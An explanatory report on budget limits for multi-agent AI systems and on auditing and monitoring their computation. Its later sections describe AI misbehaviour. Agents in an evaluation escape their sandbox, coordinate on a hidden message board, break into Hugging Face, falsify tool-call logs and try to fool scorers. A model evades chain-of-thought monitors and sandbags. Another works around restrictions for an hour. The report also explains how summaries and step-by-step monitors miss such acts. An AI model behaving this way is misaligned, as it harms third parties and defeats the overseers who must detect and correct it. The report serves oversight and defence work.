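Two limits can together cap a job's total token use even when neither does alone. If each agent uses 200,000 tokens an hour, a job limited to one hour and 20 agents at a time can use at most 4 million tokens. Without the time limit, it could use 96 million tokens a day.

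Limits of 25,000 output tokens per call and 50 calls per agent similarly cap each agent's output at 1.25 million tokens, but they don't limit the number of agents or how much each one reads. If each of the 50 calls sends a context of 200,000 tokens, the agent also reads 10 million tokens.

### Copied and shared budgets

Suppose each agent may start five others, down to three layers below the first agent. The first layer has 5 agents, the second 25 and the third 125, so with the original agent there can be 156. In general, if each agent may start b others, to a depth of d layers, the maximum is

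1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

How many tokens 156 agents can use depends on whether their budget is copied or shared. A copied budget gives every new agent its own allowance, as large as its parent's, while a shared budget gives an agent and all its descendants a single allowance to draw on. The starting allowance in the table is 100,000 tokens.

| Layers below the first agent | Maximum agents | Total with copied budgets | Total with a shared budget |
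|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 31 | 3.1 million | 100,000 |
| 3 | 156 | 15.6 million | 100,000 |

At an average price of $5 per million tokens, the first agent alone would cost $0.50 and the full tree $78. Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of around $13 per developer per active day, so one request that produced the full tree would cost about as much as six days of average use by one developer.

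Most of the agents are in the last layer. Removing that layer cuts the maximum from 156 agents to 31, while allowing each agent four children instead of five cuts it only to 85.

A shared budget limits the total number of tokens a group of agents can use, but it has to be the right size for the work. If 156 agents share 100,000 tokens, they get about 640 each on average, which is too few for most tasks. One agent can also use up the budget before the others finish.

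A parent with an allowance of 100,000 tokens can prevent that by dividing it into fixed shares, for example keeping 25,000 and giving 15,000 to each of five subagents. But if one subagent needs 20,000 tokens and another only 5,000, the first runs out while the second leaves 10,000 unused.

### Limits on the number of agents in current products

Vendors often limit the depth of delegation or the number of agents running at once. ClickHouse's *Subagents* lists the limits in a tool for building agents, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* covers those in Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the defaults for its coding agent, Codex, as of May 2026. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* says Claude Code can also run "dynamic workflows", which are scripts that Claude writes to direct many subagents. zby's *Ingest* gives the limits for these workflows in a summary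 of the documentation.

| Product | Layers below the first agent | Agents at once | Agents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickHouse | 5 | Not listed | 50 different subagents per run |
| Claude Code, subagents | 3 | 20 | No limit |
| Claude Code, workflows | Not listed | 16 | 1,000 per run |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | 6 | Not listed |

Software outside the model enforces these limits. Claude Code, for example, withholds the spawning tool from subagents at the lowest permitted layer. When 20 subagents are already running, a call to start another fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. The documentation lists some exceptions, including ultracode mode, where the limit of 20 doesn't apply.

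Claude Code's limit of 20 subagents at a time controls the rate of token use more than the total. If each subagent runs for ten minutes and uses 100,000 tokens, the limit allows 120 subagents and 12 million tokens an hour. A workflow has a limit on the number of agents, but 1,000 agents using 100,000 tokens each would still use 100 million tokens.

ClickHouse's limits are harder to convert into a total. A parent can list up to 10 subagents, which over five layers would permit 111,111 agents, but a run can load at most 50 different ones. As worded, the 50-subagent limit doesn't restrict how often a parent may call each one. A developer can also let an agent start copies of itself. ClickHouse lists no maximum for tokens or time.

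A small increase in the depth limit can allow many more agents. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, agents can delegate through five layers by default, while the sample configuration uses two. With five children per agent, two layers allow a tree of 31 agents and five layers allow 3,906, though a separate limit still applies to how many can run at once. OpenAI warns that raising the depth limit in Codex can lead to repeated delegation, and that its limit on open threads "doesn't remove the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion".

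Codex also has a batch tool that starts one subagent for each row of a table, with a default limit of 30 minutes per subagent. A table with 600 rows could use 300 hours of agent time, which would take 50 hours with six agents running at once. In OpenAI's sample prompt, Codex first creates the table, with one row for each component of a program, so the number of subagents depends on how many rows the model writes.

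By September 2026, OpenAI's listed settings for Codex included a limit on concurrent threads but none on depth. At most levels, ChatGPT delegates only when the user asks. At the highest level, Ultra, it may also delegate on its own when parallel work would significantly improve speed or quality.

Limits on each subagent are copied budgets, since every new subagent gets the full amount. Examples include Codex's 30 minutes per batch subagent and Claude Code's optional limit on a subagent's turns. When a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the software returns its output marked as partial, and Claude can resume the subagent later, so the limit covers only one stretch of work. A customer's usage allowance is shared, however, because Anthropic counts subagents' requests towards the same limits as the main conversation.

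### One token budget for all agents

Codex also offers a shared budget for a whole session. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes it as a ledger that charges every agent's responses to one account. By default, the charge for a response is

charge = 1.0 · tokens written + 0.1 · tokens read

Reading has a lower weight because it costs less, so agents can process more tokens than the limit. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 uses 12,000 of the budget. A budget of 500,000 covers about 42 such responses, or about 4.3 million tokens in total.

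An agent that is in the middle of a response when the budget runs out can finish it, and the software stops the agent the next time its usage is recorded. The total can therefore exceed the limit by one response per active agent. Vaughan estimates this excess at 20,000 tokens for ten agents writing 2,000 tokens each, but that leaves out what the agents read. If the ten agents also read a total of 100,000 tokens for these responses, the excess can reach 120,000, nearly a quarter of a 500,000-token budget.

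The software sends the model a reminder when the remaining budget falls below set thresholds, such as 100,000 and 50,000 tokens. The reminder gives the amount left in the shared budget but not the number of agents using it. If ten agents each see that 50,000 tokens remain and plan to use them all, their plans add up to 500,000 tokens. An orchestrator could avoid this by telling each subagent how much of the budget it may use.

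### Limits in dollars

A dollar limit can cover models with different prices. Anthropic offers one for sessions in Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The limit counts only model tokens, at public list prices, and adds them up across all threads, including subagents. It would not count a server that an agent rents from another company, and a customer with a discount would reach the limit before spending that amount.

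The setting takes whole cents, so "50" means fifty cents and "2500" means $25. A developer who enters "50" to mean $50 will stop the job far too early.

Claude Code has a similar option for runs without a user present. LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short* quotes its documentation, which describes the option as the "Maximum dollar amount to spend on API calls before stopping". The limit applies to each run separately, so a schedule that starts a run every hour with a $5 limit can spend up to $120 a day. Repeated runs can therefore multiply a budget, as can giving each agent its own copy of it.

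Agents can also slightly exceed a dollar limit. In a sample message from Docker, whose software runs agents from a configuration file, an agent stopped after spending $0.0312, 4% over its $0.0300 limit. Software can calculate the exact cost of a response only after the response is complete. To guarantee the limit, it would have to set aside the maximum cost of each call beforehand and refuse the call if less than that remained. Some of the budget would then usually go unused.

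A dollar limit also depends on correct prices. The overruns in Epoch AI's tests of GPT-6 Astra came from wrong prices, not from a failure of the model or the stopping rule. A separate limit on the provider's billing account could have caught the mistake, because the provider applies its own prices.

### A case of runaway use

Vaughan describes a June 2026 bug report from a user who had asked Codex for simple code reviews. The user reported that parallel agents used up the weekly allowance 20 to 50 times as fast as a single agent would. At that rate, an allowance that normally lasts a week would last between three and nine hours.

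The report lists 248 sessions over two days and 632 log entries for concurrent agent loops within one second. The entries outnumber the sessions, so they can't each represent a separate session, and it is unclear how many agents were running. The May default of six threads would have prevented 632 agents from running at once, unless someone had raised the limit or it had failed. The account comes from one user, so it is evidence that runaway delegation can happen, but not of how often it does.

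Vaughan attributes the problem to a proactive mode, in which the model's instructions allow it to start subagents without being asked. In the default mode, the instructions forbid this unless the user explicitly requests it. Both modes rely on instructions to the model, so neither sets a maximum. Vaughan advises users not to turn on the proactive mode without a token budget for the session.

The weekly allowance did act as a hard limit on the account. If the account had been billed by the token with no such limit, the same activity would have produced a larger bill. But every job on the account shared the allowance, so it did not protect the user's other work. A lower limit on the review job would have stopped it sooner and left some of the allowance for the rest of the week.

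### Telling the model how much remains

An advisory budget gives the model a chance to finish properly before a hard limit stops it. Anthropic's task budget, for example, shows the model a countdown so that it can summarise its findings as the budget runs down. Claude may go over the budget if interrupting its current action would do more harm than completing it. The effort setting is also advisory, and Anthropic describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

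A task budget counts each token once, but the bill includes the conversation each time the developer's software resends it. In the security audit described earlier, the budget counted 19,000 tokens. The provider handled nearly 36,000, because the software resent the conversation with every request, for about 20,800 input tokens, and the model wrote 15,000. Stored results can make repeated input cheaper. In a longer job, the repeated input can far exceed the budget's count.

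The countdown can also be wrong. If the developer's software shortens a long conversation by summarising it, Anthropic's server can't count the tokens the model used earlier. Suppose the model has used 100,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget. Unless the developer passes on the remaining 28,000, the countdown restarts at 128,000, and the model could use 228,000 tokens in total before the countdown reaches zero. If the developer subtracts past use but still sends the full conversation, the countdown is too low and the model finishes too early. According to Vaughan, Codex avoids the first problem by restating the remaining budget after each summary.

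Both systems show the model how much of its budget remains, but not the user. Anthropic's API does not return the countdown, so a developer has to add up usage separately. As of September 2026, Codex had no command to show what was left of the session budget, and its reminders did not normally appear in the conversation history.

How closely a model keeps to a stated budget depends partly on its training. L1, for example, was trained on maths and kept closer to stated lengths there than on other subjects. Keeping to a budget is harder for an agent than for a model writing a single answer, as L1 was, because the agent can't predict how much text its next tool call will return.

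The evidence that telling models their budget improves results is mixed. Models that were told the total and divided it themselves beat an equal split only in the shortest of the exams set by Fan and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra's pacing on the Erdős problems suggests that a countdown can affect an agent's behaviour, but the researchers had no comparison run without a countdown.

To measure the benefit of the countdown, a researcher could give the same agent the same hard limit on every task and hide the countdown in half of the runs. The score should count usable partial results as well as completed tasks. An agent that checks 12 files and clearly reports the results has achieved more than one that the software cuts off during the thirteenth file, before it reports anything, even if neither completes the audit.

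### The cost of stopping too early

A low limit reduces the loss from a runaway job, but it also stops jobs that would have succeeded. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, 60 need $4 each, 30 need $8, and 10 would never finish. If nobody can use a half-finished job, the results for three limits are as follows.

| Limit per job | Total cost | Jobs finished | Cost per finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $440 | 60 | $7.33 |
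| $10 | $580 | 90 | $6.44 |
| $100 | $1,480 | 90 | $16.44 |

The $5 limit gives the lowest total cost but wastes $200 on 40 unfinished jobs. No more jobs finish under the $100 limit than under the $10 limit, and the ten that never end cost $900 more. A developer needs a record of past jobs to find the right limit. Anthropic suggests running typical tasks without a task budget first, then starting with a budget that covers 99% of them. The cost of the same agent task can vary by a factor of two between runs, and this budget leaves more room for that than one based on the average.

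Vaughan considers a job that should use 500,000 tokens, with ten subagents writing 3,000 tokens per response. To set the limit, he adds 30,000 tokens for responses in progress and then a 20% margin, which gives 636,000. He suggests rounding this up to 700,000 or a million. The higher limit would let a runaway job use twice the expected amount before it stopped.

The loss also depends on what the software does when it reaches the limit. Claude Code keeps the partial output and history of a subagent that reaches its turn limit. If Codex's session budget runs out while it is summarising a long conversation, it abandons the summary and doesn't retry. A developer can reduce losses by having agents save their work regularly, or by setting the advisory budget below the hard limit so that some tokens remain for a final report.

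### Letting an agent ask for more

A job that stops at a low limit could also request a larger budget. In the example above, suppose each job stops at $5 and saves its state, and a reviewer lets the 30 jobs that can still succeed continue. Each needs another $3, so the total is $440 + $90 = $530 for 90 finished jobs, or $5.89 each, which costs less than any of the fixed limits.

That saving requires the reviewer to recognise the ten hopeless jobs. If the reviewer gives every job another $5, the total is $580, the same as with a $10 limit. The saving also requires jobs to resume from saved state. If the 30 jobs had to start again, they would cost another $240 instead of $90, and the total would be $680.

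Docker does not allow such requests for its budgets. When an agent reaches its step limit, the software can offer to continue, but a stop for exceeding a budget is final, and the user has to edit the configuration to raise the budget. This guards against approving extensions by habit. Someone who approves nine $5 extensions in a row turns a $5 limit into a $50 one, perhaps without deciding that the job was worth $50.

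In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator gives each subagent a goal, background information, a set of tools and a budget measured in steps. A subagent that runs into trouble can pause and send the orchestrator a message that describes its progress, requests a change and includes supporting tool results. The orchestrator can then change the subagent's goal, information, tools or budget, or stop it. If the subagent continues, it keeps the history of its work.

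Alternatively, the orchestrator can wait until a subagent finishes or runs out of steps. Feng and colleagues show why this is often too late. Suppose a subagent has to run for at least 40 steps before the orchestrator can intervene, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in its run. If the orchestrator has to respond within four steps to save the work, its chance of doing so is at most 4/40, or 10%.

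In tests of research, digital assistance and software engineering, the method raised task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative. That would raise a 50% success rate to about 54.6%. The result reflects changes to goals, information and tools as well as budgets, so it doesn't show how much the budget requests contributed.

The orchestrator is also a model, so its approval is not an outside check. It may grant too many requests, just as it may start too many subagents. If each subagent's budget can grow and the system has no shared limit, the total is again unlimited. One solution is to let the orchestrator move tokens between subagents within a shared budget and require a person to approve any increase in the total. In a tree of 156 agents that each ask once, the person would then consider only the first agent's request.

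## Checking how the computation was spent

Someone who approves a larger budget, or pays for one that has run out, may want to know whether the agents used it well. An auditor can ask how much computation a system used, on what, and why, but needs different records to answer each question.

### Amount, object and reason

Suppose an orchestrator starts ten subagents to look for security flaws in a company's code. Nine use about 60,000 tokens each and the tenth uses 600,000. The usage record shows the difference but not its cause. A log of tool calls shows that the tenth subagent opened one settings file 40 times and ran the company's tests 25 times. It may have been tracking down an intermittent flaw, repeating itself, or looking for a way to pass the tests without fixing anything. The log could look much the same in all three cases, so a reviewer would probably have to read the subagent's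 written reasoning to tell which one happened.

| Question | Main records | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much? | Bills and token counts | Charges from other companies, and computation that leaves no text |
| On what? | Logs of tool calls, results and messages | Actions outside the logged tools, and entries an agent has altered |
| Why? | Written reasoning, and the instructions each agent received | Reasons the model did not write down |

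The person checking often has only some of these records. A customer who sees the number of reasoning tokens but not their text can check how much the model reasoned but not why. Claude Code users' own records were also incomplete, so they could not tell from them whether Claude was thinking less or Anthropic was only showing less of its reasoning.

### What a summary leaves out

A subagent that uses 50,000 tokens and returns a 500-token report passes on 1% as much text as it processed, and it selects what the report includes. If the report is "no changes to the board found", the subagent may have read forty company filings or two. The report doesn't show which, so neither the orchestrator nor an auditor with only the orchestrator's record can determine it. If the orchestrator turns ten such reports into a 500-token answer, the user sees a thousandth as much text as the subagents processed.

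This filtering helps the orchestrator by keeping its context short. The auditor loses nothing if the scaffolding saves each subagent's full transcript and records which agent started that subagent. This takes little storage, since 500,000 tokens at four characters per token come to about two megabytes.

Relying on a summary of a model's reasoning is riskier than reading the full text, because the summary may omit a brief but important remark. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens about a programming task, notes in one sentence that the tests check only whether a file exists, and then creates an empty file. An accurate summary of the main steps could be that the model studied the tests, created the missing file and confirmed that the tests passed. An automated monitor that reads only this summary would have no evidence of cheating.

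### Whether longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the part that concerns reasoning into legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output). A clear explanation that omits the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage. The paper measures what a human reader could follow and treats this as a lower bound, since an automated monitor might understand more.

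How much of a model's computation shows up in its written reasoning depends partly on whether the model needs to write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything, so any working it shows is a habit that training could remove. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, the model has to write them, and a monitor may be able to read them.

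This suggests that behaviour should be easier to detect when a model reasons at length. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) tested this by comparing what a monitor inferred from models' reasoning with what the researchers knew about the models' behaviour. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The paper also found that a developer could improve monitorability at about the same capability by replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort, though this would take more computation.

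For example, suppose a model with 70 billion weights solves a task in 1,000 tokens, and one with 7 billion weights solves it equally well in 15,000. At roughly two operations per weight per token, the large model needs 140 trillion operations and the small one 210 trillion. With the small model, the developer pays for 50% more computation and gets fifteen times as much reasoning to inspect. The user probably waits longer, and the monitor has more to read.

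Extra length helps only if it contains reasoning the model needed. A model trained to hit a stated length, as L1 was, may pad its output on an easy problem with text that shows nothing more about how it reached its answer.

The relation between length and monitorability can also differ between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack, the model's system card describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". A developer therefore can't assume they will learn as much from 10,000 tokens of Astra's reasoning as from 10,000 tokens of Sol's.

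Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the idea that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, but the risk would extend to harder tasks if later models could do them without writing.

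OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Lower monitorability makes this comparison harder to interpret if the flags depend on the model's reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 90 cases. A count of 45 for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 90% of cases, or that it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor missed 55. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation.

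### More agents, more records

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from giving several agents the same context, sending messages to coordinate them, and summarising work when one agent hands it to another. An auditor therefore has several times as much to read for the same result, and much of it is about how the team organised its work.

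A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take someone 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. More broadly, current institutions assume that oversight at human speed is sufficient, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The paper also forecasts that interactions between agents could eventually outnumber those that involve people.

The structure of a team affects how hard its messages are to follow. If an orchestrator exchanges messages with 99 subagents that can't contact each other, there are 99 channels to check, compared with 4,950 if all 100 agents can contact one another. On a shared message board, an agent can also act on a message addressed to someone else or written hours earlier.

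The cause of an error can be spread over several agents' records. Suppose one subagent copies a list of directors from an old web page and notes the date. A second subagent merges the list with others but drops the date, and the orchestrator then presents the names as current. Each agent followed its instructions, and the final record contains no visible mistake. To find the cause, an auditor has to trace the claim back through two handoffs.

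### The Hugging Face incident as an audit

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

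OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all.

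Little public information exists about how much computation the agents used. OpenAI removed some figures from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. In its own account, OpenAI states only that it gave agents a range of reasoning allowances, some far above those in its products.

The investigators could reconstruct most of what the agents did on the board, but only after OpenAI expanded the set of transcripts. The first 285 or so came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and OpenAI later estimated that they covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set came from a simpler search for any agent in the evaluation that had used the board. To test its coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages and had an AI agent look for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages and probably identified the writer of six of the other seven. METR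 estimates that the final records cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board.

Parts of many transcripts were missing because the agents' computing environments had reset or the record stopped early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a web server's reply. To test this method, they hid known times and predicted them from the others. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was nine hours off.

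In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log of a tool call differ from what happened. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, though METR can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one in the transcripts, but METR believed its transcripts were the kind of record a grader would use. An auditor needs to know whether the software that writes the log runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

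The agents' reasoning was often more informative than the record of their actions, and they made little effort to disguise it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and that they would join anyway. Their goal was to learn how the evaluation scored them, and they altered records to try to fool an automated scorer. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. Astra has more control over its reasoning, so later models may not be as open.

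An agent's written reasoning gives its stated reason for an action but doesn't explain how it came to behave that way. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. METR's investigation did not cover training. According to The Decoder, METR says a full inquiry into root causes could take weeks or months.

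OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. An agent trained to persist has no good point at which to stop working on an impossible task, and each further attempt is another chance to try something forbidden.

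### When AI agents do the auditing

Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large trees of subagents. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. METR believes the investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without the agents.

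The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reporting on. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

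The investigators also had the problem that an orchestrator has with its subagents' reports. Their agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the main findings. METR searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but had no time to read much of the analysis for some of them. An early search for deception missed the altered tool calls, which follow-up work uncovered during the last visit.

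GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and made up about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lying in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed any. Using a different developer's model would reduce the risk that the auditor and subject share faults, but the developer under investigation would have to let that model read its confidential records.

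### Warnings that arrived in time

Auditing the records after an incident can explain it, but somebody has to act on them while the agents are running to prevent it. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. According to OpenAI, its staff traced this to the same kind of evaluation and saw that agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. In early July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

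The attack took place from July 11 to 13. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on July 19 and connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation, and says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that claim in hindsight and did not say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same weeks. The alert in June also shows that notifying staff doesn't ensure they will stop the work.

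### Watching whole sequences of actions

Before it knew of the attack, OpenAI had a similar problem with an internal model built to work for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which people told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and when restrictions blocked it, it spent an hour finding a way around them, whereas earlier models had given up.

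Many safety controls block, allow or ask the user about one action at a time, but a long job can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. An agent might read a customer list to check its format, copy ten rows to test a program, and later send the program's output to an outside server. A monitor that receives only the last step cannot detect that the output contains customer data.

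OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. To test it, OpenAI reran a small set of jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be low in severity.

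The post gives no figures for this test, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so the test is better evidence that the approach can work than of how well it works. OpenAI also says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less, but does not report how often it interrupted them.

This kind of monitoring did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, partly because OpenAI had focused it on employees' use of coding agents and covered research evaluations less.

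### What a monitor costs

A monitor's computation has to grow with the work it watches. If a monitor has a tenth as many weights as the agent and reads every token once, it needs about a tenth of the agent's computation, plus whatever it uses for its own reasoning. Watching 100 agents of the same kind takes 100 times as much.

A monitor that considers whole sequences may have to read the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each step.

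| When the monitor reviews the full record | Tokens read | Longest wait before a review |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 100,000 | The whole job |
| After every ten steps | 550,000 | Ten steps |
| After every step | 5.05 million | One step |

Stored results greatly reduce the computation needed for repeated reading, and a running summary reduces it further. But a summary can leave out the early step that would have explained a later one, such as the copied customer rows.

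Coordination between agents is harder to catch, because the evidence may lie in two records that each look harmless. Comparing every pair of records takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 agents and nearly 720,000 for 1,200 agents. A log of which agent read which message can narrow the search. METR relied heavily on tracing messages this way, but such a log doesn't include messages sent through an unknown channel.

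Astra's *Safety overview* says that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work in its external deployment of the model for misalignment, "with significant compute cost", but doesn't give the amount. A provider that pays for monitoring has a reason to spend less on it, just as a company selling flat-rate subscriptions may prefer short reasoning. If the monitor instead shares a budget with the agents, a runaway job can use up that budget when monitoring is most needed.

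The time people have to check alarms also limits how much monitoring is useful. Suppose a provider monitors a million sessions a day and 100 involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions produces 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would occupy about 210 people working eight hours a day. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, so frequent false alarms would also stop a lot of legitimate work. A stricter threshold for raising alarms reduces the number of false ones but misses more of the serious misbehaviour.

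Reviewing a random sample takes less work than reviewing every session and can be enough to find a common problem. If a fault affects 100 sessions and the provider thoroughly reviews 5% of all sessions, it has a better than 99% chance of examining at least one of the 100. If only one session is dangerous, the chance of examining it is 5%.
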